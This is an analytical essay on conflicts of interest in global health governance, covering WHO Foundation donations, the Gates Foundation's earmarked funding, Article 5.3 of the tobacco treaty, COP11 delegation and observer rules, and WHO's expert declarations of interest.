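Over the whole period the Foundation disclosed $82.8 million, 48% of it from anonymous gifts above $100,000. Maani and colleagues also give a figure of 62.3% for all anonymous donations, but it is less useful because it includes smaller gifts that the Foundation adds together without listing names. Few readers would expect a charity to name everyone who gave to an earthquake appeal. The article's text puts the anonymous share for the first period at 16.8%, which doesn't match its own table and would be too high for a B.

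The Foundation replied in November 2025 to a Guardian article about "dark money" rather than to the study directly. The WHO Foundation's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) states that the Foundation knows and screens every donor, and that anonymous gifts made up about 5% of contributions from 2021 to 2024. It identifies the largest previously anonymous donor as the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, the charity that owns Rolex, and states that this money pays for the WHO Foundation's own operations, not WHO's programmes.

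The 48% and 5% figures differ mainly because the WHO Foundation has since named many of the donors. The revised version of its *Contributions 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2023* lists $11.1 million from Hans Wilsdorf. That sum, the other large gifts that now have names (from the Ford Foundation, two ELMA charities and a firm called Sostech) and $375,000 from donors who still withhold their names add up to exactly the $12.9 million that the researchers had counted as anonymous for that year. On the revised table, 2023 would pass the B grade's test for naming donors.

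The study accurately described what the public could see in June 2024, though the Foundation is right that more has since been disclosed. An earlier version of the Foundation's table for 2024 listed about 61% of the money under "Name withheld by request", while its November reply put the anonymous share for that year at about 1%. The disclosure came too late for an outsider to check for conflicts while the money was being spent.

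The Foundation got more than two-thirds of its 2023 income from one donor, a watchmaker's owner. That donor has little obvious interest in health rules, which is reassuring, but a WHO programme that depended this heavily on a company would clearly conflict with paragraph 14.

The gifts from named companies are harder to judge because their stated purposes are too broad to show whether WHO could have accepted the money directly. In 2023 Meta gave $715,000 for WHO's communications department. In 2024 TikTok gave $1.5 million for digital health, and Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs, gave $2.9 million for noncommunicable diseases. Novo Nordisk's money would raise few objections if it paid for training nurses, but FENSA would not allow it to fund a guideline on obesity. Maani and colleagues had no access to the individual agreements, and they do not show that any donor changed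 a WHO policy.

Paragraph 14 also forbids giving a donor any privilege in return for money, yet the Foundation has advertised its "unparalleled access to WHO" in a press release about working with corporate partners. Jerving (2024), in *The foundation bringing in private sector finance to WHO*, describes a call that the Foundation arranged between a wealth management company's philanthropic arm, WHO's Director-General and his deputy, with Prince Harry on hand to help. A multimillion-dollar donation for WHO's work in Ukraine followed. The call was probably harmless because a wealth manager has no obvious stake in emergency medicine, but a drug company could have a commercial interest in the same access.

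The Foundation puts its donors' contributions at less than 0.5% of WHO's budget, and Jerving reports that $24 million had reached WHO in the first four years. Of the $82.8 million raised by the end of 2023, just under $40 million was for the Foundation's own operations, which the Foundation says represents four years of running costs. At this scale, these donors are unlikely to steer WHO as a whole, although $715,000 may matter a lot to a single department. WHO has also risked its reputation for fairly little money so far.

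### Influence without a commercial interest

A donor that sells nothing can still influence an organisation's work by earmarking, which means giving money on condition that the recipient spends it on a particular activity. The Gates Foundation is the main example at WHO. *Who's leading WHO?* (2025), a study by researchers at Queen Mary University of London, used the foundation's public grants database to classify every grant it made to WHO between 2000 and 2024 by disease and activity.

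They found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. Almost 60% of the money went to polio. Strengthening health systems got 0.7%, and noncommunicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide, got less than 1%. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the Gates Foundation provided 56.5% of WHO's funding for polio eradication in 2022 and 2023.

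FENSA does little to prevent this. Under its policy on foundations, foundations must align their gifts with the priorities in WHO's budget, and WHO's programmes must "strive" not to depend on a single source. The policy does not ban foundations from paying for normative work. WHO can add such a ban under paragraph 13 of the main framework where companies influence a foundation, but that would not cover a foundation that has strong views of its own.

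The grants alone do not prove that the Gates Foundation changed WHO's priorities. Member states had committed WHO to eradicating polio in 1988, twelve years before the first of these grants. The researchers accept that the problem would be solved if other donors covered what the Gates Foundation leaves out, but argue that where no large donor is interested, the result is a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. Their account of how a generous donor can distort an organisation's work without any improper motive is plausible.

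The Gates Foundation told CIDRAP that its money was a small share of WHO's funding and that it hoped the share would shrink as governments paid more. The researchers also put most of the responsibility on governments.

### What pooled and assessed funding would change

Assessed contributions, the compulsory fees member states pay based on their wealth and population, made up 75% of WHO's revenue in the early 1970s. Voluntary contributions now account for about 90%, and donors earmark roughly nine-tenths of that. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) lists concerns about this, including that it weakens WHO's democratic structures and gives a few wealthy donors undue power. In 2022 member states agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages from 16% of the core budget in 2020–21 to 50% by 2030–31.

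Assessed funding avoids earmarking because member states decide together how to spend the money. It would also let WHO turn down a doubtful gift without cancelling a programme. Pooling voluntary gifts has some of the same benefit, since no donor can tie its money to a particular project. WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies works this way and had received $10.6 million in 2025 by early December, nearly all from governments.

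Neither method removes the influence of a large contributor that might leave. Norway alone provided 46% of the emergency fund's money in that period. Compulsory fees bind only states that remain members, and the United States, long WHO's largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw. WHO has since cut its planned 2026–27 budget by $1.1 billion, to $4.2 billion, and CIDRAP considers the withdrawal a likely major reason.

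Public funding would not keep companies out of rule-writing. A firm that gives WHO no money can still supply the data for a standard, comment on the draft and lobby the governments that vote on it.

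## Keeping an industry out of policymaking: Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Tobacco companies worked against WHO by such indirect means for years, and they often hid their role. The evidence comes from millions of pages of confidential documents that lawsuits in the United States forced the companies to release. In 1999 WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed a committee of experts to search them. The committee's report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), supplied much of the case for treating this industry differently from others.

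### What the companies' files contained

In November 1988 senior executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan to counter 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme first on the list. The company used its food subsidiaries, business associations and front groups to reach ministers and WHO delegates while hiding its own role. Cigarette makers also funded and directed the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which claimed to represent farmers. They lobbied delegates from poorer countries, arguing that smoking was a rich-country concern and that the delegates' own economies depended on tobacco.

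The companies also had paid contacts inside WHO. In 1990, the American lawyer Paul Dietrich joined a committee of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. According to the documents, he billed British American Tobacco a monthly fee for at least part of his time there, and a company paper from 1991 credited him with getting PAHO to drop tobacco from that year's priorities. Dietrich denied that the industry had ever paid him for his work, and a PAHO official denied that he had any influence over tobacco policy. The documents are better evidence of what the company paid him to do than of what he achieved, because consultants have good reason to exaggerate their success.

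The committee concluded that some of the tactics had probably influenced WHO and that others had failed, but in some cases it could not tell. According to Internet Scout's *Tobacco Industry Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities*, the companies mostly did not dispute the report's contents but said they no longer used such tactics.

WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001) reports that WHO acted on one of the committee's 58 recommendations by making experts and consultants declare their interests before it appointed them. But WHO did not shut the tobacco companies out at once, and in early 2001 two of them presented their views to its scientific committee on tobacco products.

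A declaration of interests works only if people fill it in honestly, and staff can screen an organisation only if they can find out who pays for it. The tobacco companies had set up their front groups to hide that funding. When an industry has shown it will hide the information that these milder safeguards depend on, there is a strong practical argument for excluding it altogether.

### The duty and its premise

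The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) came into force in 2005 and has 183 parties, nearly all of them states. Article 5.3 requires them, when they set and carry out tobacco-control policies, to shield those policies from the tobacco industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in ways that are consistent with their own national law. Article 5.3 applies to the governments that pass tobacco laws and set cigarette taxes, whereas FENSA's tobacco ban applies only to WHO's own dealings.

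In 2008 the treaty's Conference of the Parties (COP) adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention*. The guidelines begin from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health policy. They attribute this conflict to tobacco products, which are addictive and cause disease and death.

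The word "irreconcilable" would not fit most industries. An engine manufacturer can comply with an emission limit and still make money, perhaps more than before if its rivals can't meet the limit. A cigarette maker loses customers whenever tobacco policy succeeds, so it can't be expected to support any successful policy. Governments also need little of the tobacco industry's expertise to write the rules, as is the case with alcohol.

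The case for exclusion therefore has two parts, one about the product and one about the companies' conduct. Usually both apply, but either can apply alone. A cigarette maker that had never deceived anyone would still have an interest in more smoking. If a company with a record of deception switched to a safer product, it would still be hard to trust, which is roughly the situation in the current dispute over e-cigarettes.

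### What an official should do

The guidelines contain eight recommendations, divided into 34 more specific ones. Suppose a finance ministry official is preparing a rise in cigarette tax, and a manufacturer asks for a meeting. Under the guidelines, she should agree only if the ministry strictly needs the meeting to regulate the industry or its products. A question about how tax stamps will fit on a packing line might qualify, but a general talk about the economy would not. Any meeting should be held in public where possible, for example at a hearing. Otherwise, the ministry should announce the meeting and publish a record of it.

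The company may then offer a joint project against smuggling, a voluntary marketing code or a draft of the tax law. The government should refuse all three, because the guidelines rule out partnerships, non-binding agreements and legislation that the industry has drafted or helped to draft. It should also keep the industry out of campaigns to discourage young people from smoking, even if the campaigns look sensible.

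Other recommendations concern individual officials, who should declare and sell any direct interest in a tobacco company, accept no gifts or services from the industry, and tell their employer if they plan to take a tobacco job within a set period after leaving. Governments should keep anyone who works for the industry, or for a body that furthers its interests, off committees that set tobacco or health policy and out of their delegations to the treaty's meetings. They should also ban the industry's political donations, or at least require full disclosure of them, as far as their constitutions allow.

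The government should still require companies to report their production, market share, marketing budgets, lobbying and donations, and should penalise false answers. Companies must supply these facts but may not help decide what to do with them. This separation is probably the guidelines' most useful idea for other fields, though it depends on the regulator knowing which facts to ask for.

Public bodies should also decline the industry's charitable gifts, such as a new school building. Governments should stop companies from publicising their good works, give the industry no tax exemptions or investment incentives, and tell all their departments, including those that have nothing to do with health, about these rules.

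The last recommendation deals with governments that own a cigarette company. Officials should treat it like any other tobacco firm when they set policy, keep its staff off delegations, and have one office manage the company and another regulate it. This removes the most direct conflict, but the treasury still gets the company's profits however the offices are divided, so the government as a whole still has an institutional conflict of interest.

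### How binding the guidelines are

Article 5.3 is binding, but its guidelines mostly use "should". Paragraph 5 of the guidelines encourages governments to implement them "to the extent possible" under their national law. On this reading, a minister who has a private lunch with a cigarette company's representatives has ignored a recommendation but has not clearly broken the treaty.

The other view is that the guidelines help define what the treaty requires. The parties adopted them through their conference, expressly to help governments meet their legal obligations, and the general law of treaties allows a later agreement among the parties to be used in interpreting a treaty. Guidance for Nordic officials, published by the Norwegian Government, describes the guidelines as an aid to "interpreting and meeting" the duty and adopts the test of strict necessity for meetings. On either view, a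 government that did nothing would be in breach, but it is much harder to say whether a government that has adopted only some of the measures is in breach.

National law can also work against the recommendation to reject the tobacco industry's charity. As Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) point out in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, India requires large companies to spend money on social causes.

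Governments have accepted firmer wording for the narrower task of controlling smuggling. The FCTC's separate protocol on smuggling, which the COP adopted in 2012, includes some rules on industry contact in the treaty text itself. Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* lists them. Authorities that track cigarette packs may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary. A government may not delegate its obligations to the industry, but it may make the industry pay the cost of meeting them.

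The guidelines leave enforcement to each government, which is a weakness because the body that should punish a breach may have committed it.

### What governments have done

The treaty's latest progress report, the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), relies on governments' own answers. Reports came from 129 of the 183 parties. Of these, 44% said they had measures to limit unnecessary contact with the industry, which is about 57 parties, or fewer than a third of the total. Only a quarter mentioned any significant recent progress on Article 5.3. The secretariat had changed the questionnaire, so most of the figures can't be compared with earlier years.

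These answers can overstate what a government has done, because one small measure is enough for a "yes". In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (2017), Fooks, Smith and colleagues checked whether 155 parties had implemented 24 of the specific recommendations, using laws, codes of conduct and outside databases as well as the official reports. Two-thirds of these governments had said they were protecting policy from the industry. On average they had implemented 16% of the recommendations, or about four out of 24.

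Much of that came from older rules on corruption and party funding that governments had introduced without tobacco in mind. New measures typically covered only the health ministry and did not mention third parties acting for the industry. The researchers gave full credit for partial implementation, which would raise the score, but they warn that the study may understate what governments do informally. They emailed 104 governments for more detail and got 15 replies. The data are also more than ten years old.

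The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), a more recent assessment by campaigners, ranks 100 countries on how well they resist the industry. Civil society groups score their own countries from public information, and higher scores mean more interference. Of the 90 countries also in the previous edition, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. Brunei did best with 14 points out of 100, while the Dominican Republic (98), Switzerland (96) and the United States (94) did worst.

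The three countries at the bottom have never joined the treaty. That might mean the treaty helps, but countries where the industry is powerful are also less likely to join.

Assunta's cases are more informative than the scores. Most countries reported that the industry had no seat in policy development, so companies lobbied parliament instead. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packaging by three years. Documents released by an anti-corruption commission showed that they had copied lobbyists' arguments into the bill's explanatory notes. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted in parliament that the tobacco and vape industry had successfully lobbied against a ban on sales to anyone born in 2007 or later.

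Uganda is one of only nine countries that have written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws. In April 2025, its parliament's finance committee invited British American Tobacco's local company and several allied groups to comment on tobacco taxes. Assunta counts this as contrary to the law. The case is less clear than Slovenia's because the guidelines recommend hearings over other forms of contact, so the objection must be that the committee didn't need to hear from the companies at all.

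Ralston and colleagues' introduction to a set of interview studies from Uganda, Ethiopia, India, Bangladesh and some small islands helps to explain such cases. Officials widely accepted that the tobacco industry has a conflict of interest with public health. But in Uganda, officials outside the health ministry saw keeping the industry at a distance as that ministry's job. Many officials outside health ministries work under rules that require them to consult affected businesses and attract investment, so avoiding one industry contradicts their normal duties. In Bangladesh, the national tobacco-control office lacked the money and authority to overcome officials' ties to tobacco companies.

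State ownership adds to the difficulty. Japan's government is a major shareholder in Japan Tobacco, and Assunta reports that the company's international arm lobbied Japanese embassies in at least seven countries to promote its business.

### Whether exclusion makes policy stronger

Far less research addresses whether countries with stronger Article 5.3 measures end up with stronger tobacco control. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2019 interference scores of 30 countries with WHO's later ratings of six kinds of tobacco-control measure, known as MPOWER. The main rating excluded taxes and ran from 6 to 29 points.

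A country with 10 more points of interference had a rating about 0.9 points lower, which is a small difference. Another table in the article lists the difference as 0.55 points, which is not statistically significant. A supplementary comparison of 72 countries found a difference of about 0.8 points, with much stronger statistical evidence.

The most relevant result covers only preventive measures, such as programmes to make officials aware of Article 5.3 and rules on disclosing meetings. The index gives a country up to 25 points for lacking these measures, and each additional five points was associated with a tobacco-control rating 1.2 points lower, as supporters of the article would expect. But this was the only statistically significant result among the eight in the table, and with that many tests one could easily occur by chance. The researchers found no link between interference and tobacco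 control in countries where the state owned a tobacco company or a large stake in one, although there were few such countries.

Even a solid correlation would not show that restricting contact with the industry leads to stronger tobacco laws. A government determined to reduce smoking will probably both restrict contact with the industry and ban advertising, without either measure causing the other. The index also mixes interference with policy results. New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) gives the repeal of its smokefree generation laws as one of the main reasons. If a weaker law counts as evidence of interference, countries with weaker laws will tend to score worse on interference whether or not any lobbyist was involved.

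The claim that Article 5.3 measures work rests mainly on documented cases of lobbying and on the plausible argument that less access means less influence. Ralston and colleagues, who support Article 5.3, also say the evidence that it works at national level is limited. Few governments have tried more than a fraction of the measures, so the limited evidence doesn't show that exclusion fails.

### The dispute over new nicotine products

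Tobacco companies now sell e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches, and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. They present these as a form of harm reduction, a less dangerous option for smokers who cannot or will not give up nicotine. If they are right, a company could profit by moving its customers away from cigarettes, and its conflict with public health would no longer be entirely irreconcilable.

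The COP has not accepted this reasoning. In 2018 it recognised heated tobacco as a tobacco product, which brings it under the treaty. On e-cigarettes, it had already invited governments to protect their policies from "all commercial and other vested interests", which includes vape makers with no cigarette business.

Critics reply that the treaty's own definition of tobacco control, in Article 1(d), includes harm reduction. In Filter's *"Ugly" COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage*, Martin Cullip of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance accuses the treaty's secretariat of trying to pass harm reduction off as an industry narrative. *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) describes the alliance as aligned with the industry. Filter has also complained that people who use nicotine are denied a "voice". The advocacy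 project GSTHR adds that the world has missed by a wide margin the treaty's target of cutting tobacco use by 30% by 2025.

The missed target is weak evidence for harm reduction, because governments' failure to carry out the policies they had agreed to would explain it at least as well. The complaint about consumers is more serious. Smokers and former smokers know things about quitting that officials may not, and the policy affects them most.

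Defenders of the exclusion answer that the industry is using harm reduction to regain access to policymakers. The WHO FCTC Secretariat argues in *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025) that companies make unproven health claims to sell new products and avoid regulation. It cites the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to health, who objects that companies market the products well beyond existing smokers while the health risks remain uncertain. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons*, a study of a British parliamentary inquiry into e-cigarettes, examines how investment in these products could let tobacco companies re-engage policymakers despite Article 5.3.

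The funding of some critics supports the defenders' suspicion. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, Filter's owner received $127,308 in 2024 from Global Action to End Smoking, which is funded by Philip Morris International. WHO's inquiry found that tobacco companies used third parties in a similar way in the 1990s, but outsiders can now trace the money.

However, it does not make the critics' claims about e-cigarettes false. Britain's National Health Service, which has no tobacco money at stake, also suggests vaping to adult smokers who want to quit. Evidence is needed to determine whether the benefit to those smokers outweighs the harm to young people who take up nicotine, and the answer may differ between countries.

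The parties tried to settle their position in November 2025 at the eleventh session of the COP. Several governments had proposed discussing the subject, and the COP's steering committee merged their proposals into one agenda item whose title referred to "the tobacco industry's narrative on 'harm reduction'". Critics can fairly say that the committee prejudged the question with this title, though every government that had asked for the discussion shared the concern. Brazil proposed a draft decision encouraging further measures against nicotine addiction, and Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival draft that Sassmannshausen considers closer to the industry's view. After many hours of debate, the parties did not reach consensus and postponed the matter to their 2027 session in Armenia.

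Article 5.3 need not stop regulators from using the industry's evidence in the meantime. A regulator can demand a company's data on its e-cigarettes, publish them and ask independent scientists to check them, without giving the company a part in the decision. It is harder to decide how the rule applies to consumers. The guidelines extend to anyone who works "to further the interests of the tobacco industry". WHO has struggled to define much the same wording under FENSA. A former smoker who campaigns unpaid for cheaper e-cigarettes may help the industry without working for it. Officials could reasonably look at who funds and directs a group, as WHO does when it decides whether a charity counts as a company, and hear from independent groups even when they agree with Philip Morris.

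## Who may enter the room: observers and national delegations

The tobacco treaty's conference checks the funding of outside groups in much the same way before letting them attend its meetings. It has far less control over national delegates, because each government picks its own, so a tobacco company kept out of the meetings can still try to influence a government that attends.

### Observers

An outside organisation must apply for observer status at least 90 days before a session opens. The Bureau, a small group of officers elected by the parties, reviews the application and makes a recommendation to the conference, which decides. WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025) lists the grounds for refusal, which date from 2018. A nongovernmental organisation (NGO) does not qualify if it works in only one country, has accepted tobacco industry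 money, has a vested interest in the industry, or is affiliated with it. An intergovernmental organisation does not qualify if it has accepted tobacco industry money, has a vested interest in the industry, or does work that does not contribute to the treaty.

This test is stricter than FENSA's, which depends on how much influence a funder has. Under this test, any tobacco money is enough for a refusal, which makes it easier to apply but could rule out a group that took one small grant years ago.

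Ten organisations applied for observer status before the eleventh session (COP11) in November 2025. The Bureau recommended accepting the UN's drugs and crime office, an African forum of tax authorities and a research group at Johns Hopkins University. It recommended rejecting the other seven and gave five possible grounds, but did not say which applied to which applicant. Readers therefore can't tell whether it recommended rejecting the Turkish Green Crescent Society for ties to tobacco or for working in only one country. This is unfair to the applicants and makes it hard to check whether the Bureau is consistent.

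Bureau members have had to declare their interests since 2018, according to WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference* (2019). The conference's 2018 session also adopted a screening process for observers, journalists and the public, based on a proposal in WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018). Under that proposal, an NGO collects a declaration from everyone it sends and submits one for the whole organisation. If the organisation's declaration reveals a conflict of interest, or the secretariat learns something that casts doubt on the declaration, the NGO's observer status is suspended until the conference can review the case.

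Most of the remaining observers support tobacco control, as the parties intended. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control reports that it led more than 200 civil society advocates to COP11 and the meeting on smuggling that followed (*COP11 marks critical progress in global tobacco control*, 2025).

### The public and the press

Tobacco industry representatives used to get in with badges meant for members of the public, so the parties excluded the public from the 2012, 2014 and 2016 sessions, according to the campaign group Corporate Accountability (2018). In 2018 some industry representatives registered as journalists instead, according to the group's *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference*.

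On the registration form, journalists and members of the public state whether they or their organisation receive direct or indirect support from the tobacco industry, and whether they are affiliated with it. For COP11, WHO FCTC's *Information for media* (2025) also asked journalists for a letter from their editor, a press card, a passport copy and their three latest articles. These documents can expose a lobbyist posing as a reporter, but they don't show who pays for a publication. To find that out, the secretariat depends on an honest answer or its own research. For example, the African news platform allAfrica lists Philip Morris International's science operation as a "premium partner", according to Tobacco Tactics.

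### What governments must declare

Before the 2016 session, the conference barred government delegates who were directly affiliated with the tobacco industry. The parties disagreed about this practice in 2016 and could not agree on any way to screen delegates, refuse them entry or make them sign declarations. Corporate Accountability (2018) reported that the secretariat had recommended giving itself the power to exclude people with conflicts of interest, and supported the recommendation.

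For the 2018 session, the Bureau proposed a compromise that would require declarations from NGOs but make them voluntary for government delegates. Devex's *At anti tobacco conference a race to beat industry tactics* called this a loophole.

The decision the parties adopted put the duty on governments rather than on individual delegates. As WHO describes it, a government must indicate that it observed Article 5.3 when it chose its delegation and that it was mindful of the guidelines' recommendations to keep the industry's people off delegations. The government may ask its delegates to fill in a declaration form, subject to its own procedures and laws.

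WHO FCTC's *Practical Guide for Participants* (2025) provides a sentence that a government can put in its accreditation letter for the related meeting on smuggling. The word "mindful" is weak, because a minister can consider a recommendation and still decide against it.

The optional form has two statements for the delegate to tick. The first is that the delegate has not worked for the tobacco industry, or for anyone furthering its interests, in the past five years. The second is that the delegate has never had a professional relationship with, or any funding from, a company that makes, imports or wholesales tobacco products, or from anyone who represents such a company. Officials need not count contacts that are necessary for regulating the industry. Anyone who cannot tick a statement may explain why.

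The form does not mention shares, relatives' jobs or an offer of future work. The second statement leaves out tobacco growing and retail, so a delegate who owns a tobacco farm could perhaps tick it truthfully. The five-year limit in the first statement also means little if the second covers a whole career.

Nobody outside the government has to check any of this. The Bureau examines delegates' credentials, which are letters from a minister or other competent authority naming the delegation. It met the day before COP11 opened, and the only problem it found was that the Comoros' papers were incomplete. Its report, WHO FCTC's *Credentials of participants* (2025), does not mention declarations of interest, although under the 2018 proposal the conference's decision on credentials would have referred to the states that submitted such declarations.

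A state can therefore still send a delegate with ties to the industry. This would go against the guidelines, and the state's assurance about Article 5.3 might be false, but the 2018 decision, as WHO describes it, gives nobody the power to turn the delegate away.

Some governments saw even declarations as a threat to their sovereignty. Corporate Accountability (2021) replies that the parties decided unanimously and that each may choose its own format. That is a good answer, but letting each party choose its format also makes the rule weak. In 2024 the African, American and South-East Asian regions urged the other regions to join them in submitting declarations, so at least some governments have done more than the rule requires.

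### How companies get around the rules

In 2017 Reuters published internal documents from Philip Morris International that described a covert campaign against the WHO's tobacco control treaty. Executives had met delegates secretly during the treaty's 2016 session in India. The company also wanted governments to send more delegates from ministries other than health, such as finance and trade. It replied that talking to governments was a normal part of its business.

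A declaration form would have done little against the second tactic. A finance official who worries about tax revenue may never have dealt with a tobacco company and could honestly tick both statements. The company benefits because the official's ministry already has reasons to oppose stricter rules.

A more serious allegation came in 2015, when a former British American Tobacco employee presented evidence that the company had bribed delegates from Rwanda, Burundi and the Comoros. Britain's Serious Fraud Office investigated the company and closed the case in 2021 without bringing charges. The form asks about funding, but someone who has taken a bribe is unlikely to admit it.

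Before COP11, Honduras's foreign ministry met with the private sector to coordinate the country's position, according to a government web page cited by Tobacco Tactics. British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and Philip Morris's local subsidiary attended, and the government planned to collect written contributions from companies by 20 September. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' test of strict necessity. It also meant that the companies didn't need an employee on the delegation, because officials could present the companies' views in Geneva. The Bureau found Honduras's credentials in order. It is not known whether the companies changed the country's position.

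The tobacco industry had several ways to reach the government in Brazil. Tobacco organisations attended a public meeting in the lower house of parliament on Brazil's position, and they sit on a tobacco chamber inside the agriculture ministry. In September the industry union SindiTabaco lobbied the national commission that oversees the treaty, asking it to consider the 138,000 farmers who, the union said, depended on the crop. A group of politicians and industry representatives then travelled to Geneva for COP11. They could not get into the sessions, but they met Brazil's ambassador to the UN several times. SindiTabaco said it was there to defend people in the sector, even if it had to work "behind the scenes".

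Members of parliament from tobacco-growing regions are entitled to speak for their voters, and a ban on such meetings would be hard to defend in a democracy. But the meetings gave the industry the access to diplomats that the conference had denied it. Brazil could have limited the damage by publishing a record of each meeting, as the guidelines recommend.

### What held up decisions at COP11

COP11 drew 160 parties and a record of more than 1,600 registrations, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025). It adopted the 14 decisions listed in WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025), but none covers the postponed item on nicotine addiction and "harm reduction". The parties also failed to agree on regulating and disclosing what tobacco products contain, and Sassmannshausen reports that they settled for an informal consultation group.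 A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters did not win enough support. One government withdrew its proposal for a mechanism to review how parties implement the treaty because there was no consensus.

There is good evidence that the industry lobbied. The Honduran government announced its own meeting, and SindiTabaco spoke openly about the ones in Geneva.

The evidence that lobbying caused the delays is much weaker. Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies told Sassmannshausen that interference was at an "unprecedented level" and that the composition of delegations was "a bit out of control". The anti-smoking group Action on Smoking and Health claims in its *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) that several parties are friendly to the industry or "have been infiltrated". Neither names a delegation or a delegate, so outsiders cannot check the claims.

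Lack of time explains part of the delay. The two committees that negotiate texts first met on Tuesday, the second of six days. One began with an expert report on ambitious new measures to end tobacco use, and at least 20 parties objected to a decision accepting it, according to ASH's *COP11 Day 2* (2025). The committee approved an amended text on Wednesday. It opened the item on product contents on Thursday, according to WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 5* (2025). It did not reach nicotine addiction, probably the parties' most divisive subject, until Friday, which left little more than a day to negotiate it. Both items were still unfinished on the last morning, according to WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 6* (2025).

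The conference also decides by consensus and has never used its voting procedure, according to GSTHR. A few determined governments can therefore block a text for any reason. This makes lobbying more effective, since a company needs to persuade only a few governments, but honest disagreement can produce the same deadlock.

After months of lobbying at home, Brazil still proposed the stricter of the two drafts on nicotine addiction, which is evidence that the industry did not simply control its position. The growers may have had more success on other items, such as those affecting farming. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which proposed the rival draft, had called for a working group on harm reduction at the previous session. Groups with financial links to the industry promoted that earlier proposal in 2025, but their support does not show that they wrote it or paid for it.

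Better evidence would be a company's text in a government's draft, like the lobbyists' arguments in Slovenia's packaging bill, or internal documents like those Reuters obtained.

### The cost of closed sessions

Outsiders have trouble finding such evidence partly because they see little of the negotiations. Joseph Magero, chair of the Campaign for Safer Alternatives, told HealthTimes that strict media blackouts and closed sessions let the conference make major decisions without independent scrutiny. Magero has also written for the World Vapers' Alliance, which reportedly received money from British American Tobacco. His argument still deserves an answer because the conference's decisions affect many people with no link to the industry.

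Under Rule 32, the conference meets in public unless it decides that a session should be "open" or "restricted". Accredited journalists can attend public sessions and, normally, open ones, but they have no right to attend restricted ones. Draft decisions tabled during the session go on a password-protected site for parties and observers. The official daily journal summarises the debates but usually refers to a government only as "a Party". WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 4* (2025), for instance, names neither the government that withdrew the plan for an implementation review nor those that opposed the plan.

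Keeping lobbyists out of the room stops them from approaching delegates there and watching how each delegate performs. It does not prevent meetings in capitals or at embassies, where the known lobbying before and during COP11 took place. Secrecy may even help a government that has adopted a company's position, because voters at home cannot see what it argued for. Accredited NGOs can watch the sessions they are allowed into, but most of them share one view of the industry.

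The conference could exclude the industry and still let the public watch. WHO FCTC's *Preliminary Journal* (2025) announced webcasts of a ministerial round table and a "strategic dialogue", both outside the official proceedings. Webcasts of the committees would show which governments objected to a text without giving companies a seat or a chance to speak. Companies could also watch and pressure a government overnight, and delegates might find it harder to compromise on camera. Those are good reasons to keep small drafting groups private, but weaker reasons to close a committee in which any party can speak.

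### Disclosure without exclusion at the climate conferences

The UN climate conferences are more lenient. They ask participants to disclose their affiliation but do not exclude anyone for working in the fossil fuel industry. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 1,600 fossil fuel lobbyists at the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, or about one in 25 participants. It had counted 1,773 the year before in Baku. Both counts use a broad definition of a lobbyist, which includes people from trade associations as well as oil company staff.

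Disclosure makes lobbyists easier to count, but judging by these counts, it does not seem to have kept many away. The counts also don't measure how much the lobbyists achieved, since an oil company's engineer may have come to discuss carbon storage, and a government with no lobbyists on its delegation may still defend its oil exports. The tobacco conference has a stronger protection because it bars companies from attending as observers, but it does not require individual government delegates to disclose their ties. It could add that requirement while still excluding tobacco companies, and publishing the disclosures would let journalists and rival delegations check them.

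## Declarations of interests by individual experts

WHO requires outside scientists to declare their interests if they join its expert committees, write studies for it or review its draft guidelines. WHO's *Is a Declaration of Interests Required?* (2014) exempts government delegates and observers at the World Health Assembly, who represent a country or an organisation and do not claim to be impartial. A drug company employee would therefore have to declare her job if she advised WHO in a personal capacity, but not if she attended the Assembly as a government delegate.

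### What an expert must declare

Suppose WHO is preparing a guideline on a new influenza vaccine and wants to invite a virologist. Three years ago she earned $4,000 advising the vaccine's manufacturer. The company also gives her university laboratory a research grant, and her husband owns $8,000 of the company's shares.

She must declare all three. The questions about jobs, consulting and research funding on WHO's standard form, issued in September 2014, go back four years and set no minimum amount. A grant to her research unit counts even if she received none of the money. Equipment, paid travel and other support in kind count once they exceed $1,000 in total. Investments count if they are worth more than $5,000, and her husband's and children's interests count as hers. She can leave out pension funds and other broadly diversified funds that she does not control.

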